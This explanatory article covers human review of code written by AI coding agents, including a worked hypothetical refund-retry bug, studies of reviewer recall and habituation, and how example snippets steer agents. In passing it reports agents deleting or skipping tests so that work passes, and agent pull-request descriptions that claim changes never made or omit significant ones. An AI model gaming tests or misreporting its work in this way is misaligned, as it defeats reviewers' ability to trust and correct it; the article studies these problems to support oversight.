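# Human-in-the-loop verification of AI-generated code: example snippets, compliance agents and selective review

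## How AI-written code is produced, reviewed and merged

Human-in-the-loop verification of AI-generated code means checking code that a language model wrote, while people make the final decision on what goes into use. The code usually comes from a coding agent, which is a language model that reads a repository (the folder that holds a program's source files and their history), edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes this process as a loop in which the model calls a tool, reads the result and tries again until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot all work roughly like this.

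For decades, the main safeguard against bad code was a colleague who read it before it was merged. Agents write code far faster than colleagues read it. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, the amount of code in each change that a person submits roughly doubled within a year. In response, teams have added other safeguards alongside human reviewers, and sometimes use them instead.

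### From request to production

In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs a payment service, a program that sends charges to an outside payment company. A developer asks a coding agent to add full and partial refunds, and to retry when the payment company does not respond. This request, called the prompt, can also include an example snippet (also known as a few-shot example), a short piece of code for the agent to imitate, such as an existing function that charges cards the way the team likes.

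A team usually keeps its house rules, the standing conventions and requirements it sets for its own code, in a context file. This is a text file in the repository, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that a coding agent loads at the start of a session. The shop's context file includes the rule that every outgoing payment call must carry an idempotency key, a token that makes a repeated request take effect only once. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a practical reason for keeping rules there: when a conversation grows too long, the software compresses it into a summary, and detailed instructions from early on may be lost. Like snippets and rules, a plan can shape the code before it is written. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent proposes what it will do and edits nothing, which gives the developer time to object.

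Anthropic divides the session that follows into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, though these phases blend together. For the refund task, the agent might take dozens of steps, searching for the existing charging code, reading a few files, writing new functions, running the tests (small programs that call the code and compare the result with an expected one), reading an error message and editing again. The developer can interrupt at any point but doesn't have to be present. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that works in the background, in its own temporary environment, for at most 59 minutes a session. The model that wrote the code is also the first to judge it, because the work usually stops when the model decides that it has finished or needs more information, as Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains.

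The agent produces a change, or diff, which is the set of lines added, altered or removed in one unit of work. The refund change has 600 lines, including tests that the agent wrote itself. The agent submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review before anyone merges it into the shared code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a pull request collects the diff, the discussion, the results of automatic checks and a description of the change in one place. The agent also writes the description for the refund change.

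Continuous integration (CI) is a service that automatically runs tests and other checks on every proposed change. Many of these checks are deterministic, meaning they are programs that use no language model and always return the same result for the same code. Some checks are only advisory, while one that blocks a merge or an action when it fails is called a gate. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* lists the common gates as an approving review from at least one other collaborator and a pass on every required check. The merge button stays disabled until both requirements are met. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, CI does not run on Copilot's pull requests by default until a person allows it, because CI jobs can have access to secrets such as passwords and the agent may have edited the files that define those jobs.

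A team may run a compliance agent alongside CI. This is a language model, separate from the session that wrote the code, that checks a change against stated rules. Finally, a human reviewer reads some or all of the diff, asks for any revisions and approves it, and someone merges the change.

Supervision can continue as merged code is released to the machines that serve customers. Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends sending only part of the real traffic to a new version at first, because test environments never match production exactly and some defects will get through. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, reports that Google's reliability engineers assume every new release may contain bugs. After release, the team watches the logs, which record what the program did, and can roll back to the previous version if something looks wrong. The shop can return to last week's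 code in minutes, which prevents further damage but does not recover a refund it has already paid.

### The fault in the refund change

Suppose the refund change gets all the way through. The tests pass, a colleague skims the 600 lines and approves, and the shop releases it. Among those lines is this retry loop, as invented as the shop itself:

```python
def send_refund(payment_id, amount):
    for attempt in range(3):
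        key = str(uuid.uuid4())
        try:
            return provider.post(
                "/refunds",
                body={"payment": payment_id, "amount": amount},
                headers={"Idempotency-Key": key},
                timeout=5)
        except Timeout:
            time.sleep(2 ** attempt)
    raise RefundFailed(payment_id)
```

An idempotency key works only if each retry sends the same key. The payment company Stripe explains in *Idempotent requests* that its server uses the key to recognise retries. In the first version of Stripe's API, the server stores its reply to the first request and returns that reply whenever it receives the key again. The code above creates the key inside the `for` loop, so each attempt gets a new key and the payment company cannot tell a retry from a new request.

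Suppose a customer paid €80 and sends back an item worth €30. The loop sends a request for a €30 refund. The payment company pays it, but the reply takes longer than five seconds and the loop stops waiting. One second later the loop sends the request again with a new key, the payment company pays another €30, and this time the reply arrives. The customer has received €60, but the program has recorded one successful refund.

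The payment company's own limits may not prevent a double refund. Adyen's *API idempotency* notes that, by default, the total refunded on a payment cannot exceed the amount captured, meaning the sum taken from the customer. That rule would stop a second refund of the full €80, but it would allow two refunds of €30, or any double refund where each refund is at most half the payment.

The fix is to move the line that creates the key above the `for`, but the error is harder to notice. The loop creates a random key of the type Stripe suggests, and every outgoing call carries one, so the code satisfies the house rule as written. The rule omits the requirement that a retry carry the same key. The agent's tests replace the payment company with a stand-in that either answers at once or times out without paying anything, so no test covers the case where the money went out but the reply was lost. The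 pull request description is also accurate: "Adds full and partial refunds with automatic retry. All provider calls carry an idempotency key."

### What code review was for

Formal code review goes back to Michael Fagan's work at IBM in 1976, when groups went through code line by line in long meetings. Most teams know a much lighter version, in which one or two colleagues look at a small change in a web tool when they have time. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied this lighter version at Microsoft by watching and interviewing 17 developers, surveying 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorting 570 review comments by subject.

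Finding faults was the most common reason programmers gave for reviewing code, and 44% ranked it first. But only 14% of the review comments concerned defects, mostly small logic errors such as a forgotten corner case, while 29% proposed improvements such as making the code more readable or tidier. The gap looks similar at Google. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) asked 44 engineers about one of their recently reviewed changes. Two said the comments had found a bug, yet all 44 agreed that review at Google was valuable.

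Part of that value was shared knowledge. An early Google employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review mainly to force developers to write code that others could understand, and that people also expected it to ensure that more than one person knew each piece of code. Another part was consistency with team conventions. Microsoft's programmers mostly said that at least one reviewer on each change checked naming and formatting, though some complained that this made it easy for reviewers to look busy while missing a security problem.

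Review also established who was responsible for the code. Managers at Microsoft wanted it partly to prevent anyone from making changes secretly, and an approval puts a second name beside the author's. GitHub applies this to agents too. Where a repository requires approvals, approval from the developer who asked Copilot for the change does not count, so somebody else has to approve it. Otherwise, one person could request code and approve it alone.

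All of this depended on what Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, describes as a happy accident: a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, so review kept up and the team learned its own system along the way. At Google, the review load was modest before coding agents. The median change touched 24 lines, the median developer wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four, and developers spent a median of 2.6 hours a week reviewing. The refund change is 25 times the median size, and an agent can produce it in minutes. Giving reviewers proportionally more time would not be enough, because earlier studies that Sadowski and colleagues cite found fewer useful comments as changes grew.

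A second condition, which gets less attention, was that the author of a change knew why it looked the way it did and a reviewer could ask. Reviewers at Microsoft said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and in 20% to 40% of cases they talked to the author in person. An agent also weighs options as it works, but Osmani points out that tools usually discard this reasoning once the diff exists, so the reviewer has to reconstruct it. He thinks this can be fixed by having the agent attach a log of what it intended and what it ruled out. That seems right, but the agent writes the log too, so someone still has to believe or check it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that practitioners sharply disagree about how much a person should still read.

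### Checking the code, its behaviour and the agent's account

A human or automated reviewer can examine a change's source code, the behaviour of the running program, or the agent's account of its work. These can be inconsistent with each other, as they are in the refund change.

A person, a deterministic check or a compliance agent can check the text by reading the diff. This can reveal the misplaced line before any customer triggers it, provided the reader knows what a key is for. Precision and recall measure how well such a checker does. Precision is the share of its warnings that are right, and recall is the share of real faults that it finds. Raising one tends to lower the other. A checker that flagged every payment call in the shop's code would catch the refund loop, but it would also give so many false warnings that people would soon ignore it.

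Checking behaviour means running the program and comparing what it does with what somebody has decided it should do. A specification states what the code should do, for instance that one refund request pays out at most once, however often the connection fails. Tests check particular cases of the specification. When the agent writes the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests. When it can edit the tests, it can make them pass without correcting the code, and GitHub's guidance on reviewing AI-generated code warns of agents deleting or skipping tests instead of fixing the fault. Hidden tests, which the coding agent cannot see while it works, prevent some of these problems. Logs record behaviour after release, and the payment company's log would show two €30 refunds on one order a few seconds apart.

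The agent's account consists of the pull request description, the closing summary, the code comments and any statement that the tests passed. It is the quickest of the three to read, and it usually matches the code. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 pull requests from five agents using signs such as whether a description that mentions tests comes with changed test files. They found that 1.7% of the descriptions clearly did not match the code, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The true share may be higher, since the score had a precision of 74% and a recall of only 55% on a hand-labelled sample. Of the 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions that they sorted by type, 45% claimed changes the agent had never made, the largest group, and 22% left out significant changes.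 *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally match their diffs in meaning.

Both studies measure how closely a description resembles the diff, but a description can match the diff and still lead a reader to the wrong conclusion. The refund description would probably score well in both studies, because the diff does contain refunds, a retry loop and a key on every call.

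## What people catch when they read AI-written code

Teams compare every other safeguard with a colleague who reads the whole diff, so it matters how well that colleague finds faults. The natural measure is recall, the share of faults that the reviewer finds. Recall is hard to measure because someone has to know how many faults the code contained, including those nobody noticed. Researchers can plant faults and count the ones reviewers report, but the best-known figures on code review come from studies that counted only what reviewers found.

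### Review before coding agents

The most quoted limits on code review come from SmartBear, a company that sells review software. For ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers on Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing product used SmartBear's tool to review every change before it entered the shared code. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, SmartBear's own summary on AgileConnection, draws on 2,500 of these reviews, covering 3.2 million lines. It recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after about an hour. The 600-line refund change exceeds the 400-line limit, and a colleague reading it at the maximum recommended speed would need 72 to 90 minutes, longer than the recommended hour.

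These limits are based on defect density, the number of defects reviewers reported per 1,000 lines. Density dropped sharply once a change passed 200 lines, and SmartBear took this to mean that reviewers were missing more defects. They probably were, but density also depends on how many defects the code contained, and a very large change may consist mostly of repetitive lines.

Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* quotes details of the full study that the summary leaves out. A "defect" was any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, a much wider category than bugs. Reviewers found an average of 32 defects per 1,000 lines, but found none in 61% of the 300 sampled reviews. When they read faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. The study had no control group.

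SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* cites the Cisco study and says that spending 60 to 90 minutes on 200 to 400 lines "should yield 70-90% defect discovery". The Cisco data cannot support that rate because they measure how many defects reviewers found per 1,000 lines, not how many they missed.

LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) cites a more modest figure from 2008 research by Capers Jones. Formal inspections, of the kind Fagan introduced at IBM, found 60% to 65% of latent defects, compared with around 30% for most forms of testing. One colleague who reads a diff in between other tasks probably finds less, so Jones's figure for inspections is better treated as an upper limit than as a typical result.

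Another finding from the Cisco study has become more relevant now that agents describe their own work. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had annotated the change to guide the reviewer, and those reviews reported hardly any defects. SmartBear considered two explanations. Authors who explain their code may notice and fix their own mistakes first, or reviewers may merely confirm each annotation, turning review into "a matching game". SmartBear read 300 of the annotated reviews, saw reviewers arguing with the notes and looking elsewhere in the code, and chose the first explanation. Conley leans towards the second, and points out that the study never reported how often reviewers found defects in the annotated lines. In the refund change, a reviewer playing the matching game would check the description's claim that all provider calls carry an idempotency key, find a key on every call, and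 never ask whether a retry reuses the key.

In the Microsoft study by Bacchelli and Bird, 14% of review comments concerned defects. This is not the share of defects that reviewers found, since nobody knew how many there were. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned logic, such as a wrong condition in an `if` statement, while six concerned high-level problems and five concerned security. Bacchelli and Bird warned teams against relying on review for quality assurance, because it rarely turned up deep or subtle problems.

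They trace this to how well reviewers understand the code. Programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding of the change. In the survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that people who know the files give different feedback. Respondents mostly described that feedback as deeper and more likely to include subtle defects. The fault in the refund loop is a single misplaced line, but a reader has to know how the payment company treats keys to notice it.

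### How people review agents' pull requests

In practice, people may seldom read agents' code in full. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (May 2026), Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. They found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of the 12,975 reviewed pull requests, agents alone reviewed 59%, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed 31%. Overall, a person visibly took part in reviewing about 16% of the pull requests.

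A maintainer can read a diff carefully and merge it without commenting, but Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed because they couldn't tell which ones had been read. They also counted a bare "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review, which can overstate how much review took place.

It would also be wrong to blame the 61% on agents alone. Duma and colleagues made a second comparison, limited to repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people:

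| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number examined | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| A person visibly took part | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Of those reviewed: agents only | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Of those reviewed: people only | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Of those reviewed: both | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Human comments that give an agent instructions | 25.9% | 1.6% |

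In these repositories, people took part about equally often whether the author was a person or an agent. The much higher share of unreviewed changes in the full sample comes from the other repositories, where roughly three quarters of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. People's involvement took a different form when the author was an agent. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, such as "fix this", and people reviewed these pull requests without any agent's help far less often than they did those written by people. Duma and colleagues did not control for the size or complexity of the changes or measure whether the reviews caught anything.

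Reviewers also seem to approve agent pull requests more often as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, using 11,429 reviews from the first seven months of 2025. Between the first and last tenth of a reviewer's experience, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The pull requests did not get smaller over the period. Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient towards everyone.

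Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that people stop looking closely after many uneventful approvals. They acknowledge that the agents may have improved, since all of the main ones received updates in 2025, but they argue that reviewers who had rationally learned to trust an agent would approve more and still comment as much as before. This argument is weak because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. A better argument is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval while the calendar date hardly did, although the two are hard to separate because each person gains experience over time.

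Practitioners, however, say they are more cautious with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. Of these, 64.9% said they start with less trust in the AI's. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI's pull request, compared with 19.4% for a person's. For an AI's pull request, 55.2% said their own reasoning through the critical cases would be enough evidence to approve, compared with 28.5% for a person's. Such reasoning would expose the refund fault, because one critical case for any retry is a request that succeeded but whose reply was lost. The approvals that Yu and colleagues counted give some reason to doubt that people still do this by the tenth pull request of the day.

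### Why AI-written code may be harder to review

A developer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will usually fail. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis calls this a built-in control gate and argues that it disappears when someone reviews an AI's change that has already passed CI. Nothing then forces the reviewer to understand the code, and people are bad at judging how well they understand things. Spinellis cites an experiment on the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believed they understood everyday devices such as can openers and sewing machines far better than they did.

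Reviewers of human-written code never had to understand it, but its author did. With an agent's change, there may be nobody who understands the code. In the LeadDev article, Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb worries about code that reaches production with "zero people" understanding it.

Spinellis's second reason is that faulty AI code looks right. People make mistakes for reasons such as overload, overconfidence or a misread requirement, and a reviewer who thinks differently has a fair chance of noticing them. A language model produces the most probable continuation of what came before, so even its mistakes tend to resemble ordinary code. The refund loop, for example, has a timeout, increasing waits between attempts and a random key of the recommended type, so a reader who checks for the usual features will find them all.

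The third reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system more than it deserves and so to check less. It can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion or overlook a problem that the system did not flag. The second danger is greater in the refund change because the tests pass, and a reviewer who relies on that result has little reason to think of the missing test.

Spinellis draws these reasons from psychology and from how language models work, and offers no new measurements of reviewers.

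### Experiments on reviewers

Several experiments have tested whether people trust code more merely because they are told a machine wrote it, by changing the label on the code and checking whether people review it differently.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as each reviewed four short Python files. Programmers wrote all of the code before October 2021, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool, rotating the labels so that different participants saw the same passage with and without one. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer where the code was more complex. Their eye movements, which tend to get shorter when people read closely, stayed about the same length. Twenty of the 32 said they applied the same criteria to labelled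 and unlabelled code. Fourteen used the prompt in the label, some by treating it as a requirement and checking the code against it.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports a larger experiment in which 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed revision to some code. The revision was correct or incorrect, the code was simple or complex, and a label named a human or an AI as the source. The label had no statistically supported effect, but reviewers accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) likewise found that ratings did not depend on whether the author had supposedly used AI, though they did depend on whether the author was supposedly a junior or a very senior engineer. Its participants reviewed four pieces of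 code, three of which contained two to four planted bugs.

Two smaller studies summarised by Rahman and colleagues suggest that labelling code as AI-written can make people more careful. In one, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when they believed a machine had written them. In the other, 28 students repaired code from a language model, and those who knew its source put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better.

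These results count against the simplest version of automation bias, in which the word "AI" makes reviewers less careful. They do not settle whether agents' code is harder to review. An experiment on labels has to keep the code the same, so it cannot measure the effect of the plausible appearance that worries Spinellis. The conditions were also much easier than a normal working day. Khojah and colleagues gave people up to ten minutes for files that averaged 77 lines, a pace within the Cisco speed limit, and participants had no other work waiting.

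The experiments also do not measure recall, the share of faults that reviewers find. Khojah and colleagues planted faults to make the task realistic, but they told participants that nobody would score their performance, and did not score it. The other two recent experiments measured ratings and decisions to accept. This evidence does not show how many faults a careful reader would find in a 600-line change written by an agent, but the finding on complexity suggests that the number depends heavily on the code.

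Automatically generated review comments can also influence human reviewers. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested in a controlled experiment whether an automatically generated review helps a person find more problems, work faster or feel more confident. According to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the generated reviews redirected the attention of expert developers, who then found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. The developers did not save time or gain confidence. Language models have improved a lot since 2024, so a current one might well point to the serious faults. The effect on attention is likely to last longer, since a reviewer who starts from a list of comments will tend to look where the comments are.

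### What developers report about their own reading

Surveys reach more people than experiments do, but they record what respondents believe or are willing to admit. Two of the most quoted surveys also come from companies that sell code review or pay for the research.

In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. The survey also found that 61% think AI often produces code that looks correct but is not reliable, and 38% say that reviewing it takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's code. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* reports these results and states in its headline that nearly half of developers do not check AI-generated code, but in the text below that fewer than half check it before committing it to the repository. These two statements do not quite agree, and neither covers later review,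 when a colleague may check the same code in a pull request.

In LeadDev's 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*). CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey. The figure is much higher than the 16% visible human participation on GitHub, but the survey covers organisations rather than public repositories and includes reviews that leave no visible record.

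The respondents' other answers suggest that much of this manual review is shallow. When reviewing a change, 58% said they understand its intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Two thirds said pull requests had grown. Only 22% said their organisation tracks the defects that reach production, so most organisations have little chance of finding out what their reviewers miss.

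*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people about how they read AI-generated code. A quarter said they thoroughly read every line before running it. About 99% had at some point accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported this less often, with a correlation of −0.53. That is fairly strong for a survey and fits the idea that reading helps people catch bugs, but both measures are self-reported, and careful readers may also be more experienced or work on easier code.

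### Skill and future reviewers

Reviewers need to know the code to review it well, and until recently they learned much of it by writing it. The LeadDev article argues that developers who only write prompts and inspect the output will gradually lose the judgement they need to catch an agent's mistakes. The article is based on interviews and does not measure skill, but its argument is consistent with what Microsoft's programmers said about familiarity. If agents write the next five years of the shop's payment code, fewer of its developers will have worked with idempotency keys, and more of them will miss the problem in a loop like the one in the refund change.

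Developers widely share this concern. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, only 1.7% of respondents disagreed that juniors who rely heavily on AI will build fragile mental models, meaning a poor sense of how the software works. About twice as many respondents thought senior developers benefit most from AI (38.8%) as thought juniors do (19.8%). Developers' confidence may also be a poor guide to whether their code is secure. Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 47 participants in which those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. The experiment tested people while they had the assistant, so it doesn't show whether skill declines over time.

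Fatigue could weaken review well before skills fade. Fong-Jones told LeadDev that people who review code all day become tired and start approving everything. Honeycomb has about twice as many pull requests as a year earlier but only about 40% more engineers, and its security controls still require a person to review each pull request. Some of its teams now sit together and direct the AI as a group, so several people already understand the code when it is written. This also satisfies the requirement for a second person. Honeycomb has found that this approach works best on new projects, so it would be less useful for a refund feature in an existing payment service.

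## Steering the assistant with example snippets

By adding an example snippet to the prompt, a developer can make the agent more likely to write correct code, which leaves reviewers fewer errors to catch.

### How examples in a prompt work

A language model continues the text in its prompt, so a few solved examples of a task usually lead it to write another solution in the same form. Researchers call this in-context learning. The examples don't change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so the effect ends once the examples are no longer in the prompt.

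*What Makes Good In-context Demonstrations for Code Intelligence Tasks with LLMs?* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard format for a prompt with examples. The prompt starts with an instruction, followed by a few inputs paired with their correct outputs, and ends with a new input without an output. To get a bug fixed, for instance, a developer shows the model several pieces of faulty code, each followed by its repaired version, and then the code that needs repair.

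Coding agents seldom get such tidy pairs. An agent's prompt contains the request, the context file, perhaps a snippet, and every file the agent has opened during the session. The agent can follow patterns in any of this, including code that nobody meant as an example.

An agent may also copy the look of a snippet and miss the reason it works. *Show and Tell* (Bohr, 2025) cites a 2022 study in which examples still steered the format of a model's answers after researchers had scrambled which answer went with which input.

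### The refund prompt with and without a snippet

The developer at the online shop might have started with a prompt like this, which contains the house rule and no example:

```text
Add full and partial refunds to the payment service.
Retry when the payment company does not respond.
House rule: every outgoing payment call must carry
an idempotency key.
```

The faulty loop satisfies every line of it. The second version adds the function that the shop already uses to charge cards:

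```text
Handle keys and retries the way this function does:

def charge_card(order_id, amount):
    key = str(uuid.uuid4())  # one key per charge, reused by every retry
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return provider.post(
                "/charges",
                body={"order": order_id, "amount": amount},
                headers={"Idempotency-Key": key},
                timeout=5)
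        except Timeout:
            time.sleep(2 ** attempt)
    raise ChargeFailed(order_id)
```

The rule requires a key but doesn't specify when the program should create it or how long it should stay the same. The snippet shows both for retries inside the function, because it creates the key before the loop and sends the same key with every attempt. An agent that copies this structure and replaces charges with refunds will write the correct loop, even though the prompt never explains how the payment company treats keys.

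If the server crashes halfway through and a background job calls the function again, the function creates a new key and the customer can still receive two refunds. Preventing that would require saving the key in a database before the first attempt, which the snippet doesn't do. The snippet's three attempts and five-second timeout may also suit charges but not refunds. The agent can learn which line matters only from the comment, which is really a short written rule.

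### Bohr's comparison of examples and instructions

Bohr tested how well examples and instructions control the style of generated code, mainly its length. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same program in 160 separate sessions. The program had to find data files in a folder, check that they contained four required columns, calculate three statistics and save the results. The model wrote a draft in the first turn of each session, then received it back in the second with a request to improve its readability, maintainability and error handling.

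The sessions differed only in the system prompt, a standing message that precedes the user's request. In 40 sessions it was empty. In another 40 it contained instructions to write the minimum code that works, avoid defensive checks unless required, and leave out docstrings (descriptions inside the code) when a function's name made its purpose obvious. A third group got two very short example functions without any instructions, and the last group got both the instructions and the examples. Bohr measured length in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes.

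| | No guidance | Examples | Instructions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of first draft, in tokens | 2,560 | 2,036 | 1,113 | 759 |
| Functions per file | 3.17 | 4.41 | 1.99 | 2.21 |
| Docstrings per function or class | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.379 | 0.280 |
| Tokens added in revision | 266 | 268 | 175 | 126 |
| Growth relative to first draft | 10% | 13% | 16% | 17% |

Examples alone shortened the first draft by 20%, instructions alone by 57%, and the two together by 70%. During revision, drafts written from examples grew by as many tokens as unguided drafts. Bohr concludes that examples shape the first draft but then lose their influence, while instructions continue to constrain the code as it grows.

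The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second depends on how one measures growth. Instructions led to smaller additions in absolute terms, but those drafts were also much shorter to begin with. The last row of the table, calculated from Bohr's averages, shows that the unguided drafts grew least in proportion to their length. The advice to combine examples with instructions still holds, because the revised programs were about 2,830 tokens long without guidance and about 890 with both.

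The comparison also gave instructions an advantage, because they explicitly asked for brevity while the example functions were just short. Neither example function had a docstring, yet the drafts written from examples had one on nearly every function. Those drafts did follow the examples in dividing work into small functions. This suggests that examples are better at showing what to include than what to leave out, which should help the refund snippet, since it shows where to put a line.

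Bohr used one model, one task, one set of instructions and one pair of examples. The examples suited the task unusually well, since one of them calculated the same three statistics the program had to report. Of the 320 programs, 317 passed the correctness test, but the test only ran each program on a five-row file and checked that it produced some results. The refund loop would also pass such a lenient test, so the experiment cannot show whether examples prevent faults.

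### Choosing examples

In the simplest method, a developer picks a snippet by hand and uses it for every task of that kind. Software can also search a collection for the examples most similar to each new task. Gao and colleagues compared fixed and searched examples in 2023 on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, with four examples per prompt. On short bug fixes, the share of answers identical to the programmer's own fix rose from 10% with randomly picked fixed examples to 30% with examples chosen by similarity. When the model wrote new Python code from a description, the gain was smaller, from 16% to 18.5%. A new bug often closely resembles an old one, which may explain the difference. BM25, a decades-old formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, was the best search method overall and one of the simplest.

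However, snippets that share words with a task can be poor examples for it. In *DemoCraft*, Joshua and Sreejith (2024) point out that many programming puzzles feature Alice and Bob playing a game but may need different algorithms. Their alternative, which trains extra tokens to represent the kind of problem, scored higher than similarity search. They tested it only on a small model that, even with this help, solved 4% of one set of problems at the first try, so their warning about shared words is more useful than the result. A search of the shop's code for "refund" might well return the function that emails customers about refunds and miss `charge_card`.

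Another approach is to test the examples themselves, because a correct solution to one problem can still be of little help to the model on others. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) has a model attempt five practice problems several times, then puts each of the better solutions into a prompt as an example and checks how much it helps with the other problems.

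Teams also have a large supply of examples in the changes they have already accepted. In *Learning to Commit*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt 24 past changes from a company's repository without seeing the answers. After each attempt, the agent compared its version with the one experts had approved and recorded the lesson in a file. The file is more like a set of written rules than a collection of snippets. On seven later tasks, the files the agent edited overlapped 80% with those in the approved change, compared with 61% without the lessons. Its changes were 69% longer than the approved ones, compared with 159% longer without the lessons. These figures come from the best of four ways of building the file. Another of the four did not improve overlap and made the changes slightly longer. Seven tasks from one repository are too small a sample to conclude much about other teams.

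### Order and number

With Codex, Gao and colleagues usually got better results when the most similar example came last, next to the new task. The advantage was small and inconsistent, with this order scoring best in 17 of 27 comparisons. The order probably matters even less now. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models used a fact from the far end of a 128,000-character prompt as reliably as one next to the code they were editing. That study tested facts, though, and a model could still be more sensitive to the order of examples than to the position of a fact.

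Four examples were enough to reach at least 94% of the best score on each of Gao and colleagues' three tasks. Bug fixing got much worse at 64 examples because Codex accepted only about 8,000 tokens, so the researchers had to cut most of the examples short. Such tight limits have largely gone away.

*Does Few-Shot Learning Help LLM Performance in Code Synthesis?* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that the choice of example made a large difference and that gains levelled off after about six examples. The examples were sample inputs and outputs for a function, such as `[1,2,3]` becoming `[2,3,4]`. The study scored each one by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct program a higher probability. For the model CodeLlama, perplexity was 3.21 with no example, 1.76 with the best single example and 3.35 with an average one, so an arbitrary example was no better than none. A developer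 who has time to provide only one snippet should probably choose it carefully.

### Snippets and the existing code

In a real repository, a snippet competes with the existing code. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 5,625 trials with the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents had to add a feature to an existing web service, and hidden tests accepted two correct solutions that differed in style, such as returning an identifier as the number `1` or the text `"1"`.

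When the researchers removed the relevant existing code, the agents almost always made the same choice. When all the existing code used the opposite style, the agents followed it in 359 of 360 trials. They mostly followed the code closest to the new feature. In a small service for managing tasks and projects, an agent writing a new task feature followed the style of three task files in 96% of trials, but followed the style of three project files in only 4%.

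Adoption depended on both the number of examples and which files they were in. It rose from 21% with one matching task file to 49% with two and 96% with three. In one setting, though, a single example in the file that lists tasks led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to adopt it in 11 of 15 trials, while two examples in the other task files never did. Zhu and colleagues could not explain why the file that lists tasks had so much influence.

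They then made all the existing code conflict with the style they wanted and tried to change the agents' choice through the prompt. The table shows how many of 15 trials produced working code in the requested style. The second task was to put the reply inside an outer `data` field.

| | No guidance | Snippet | Written rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, identifier as text | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
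| Claude Sonnet 4.6, outer field | 0 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Sol, identifier as text | 0 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Sol, outer field | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

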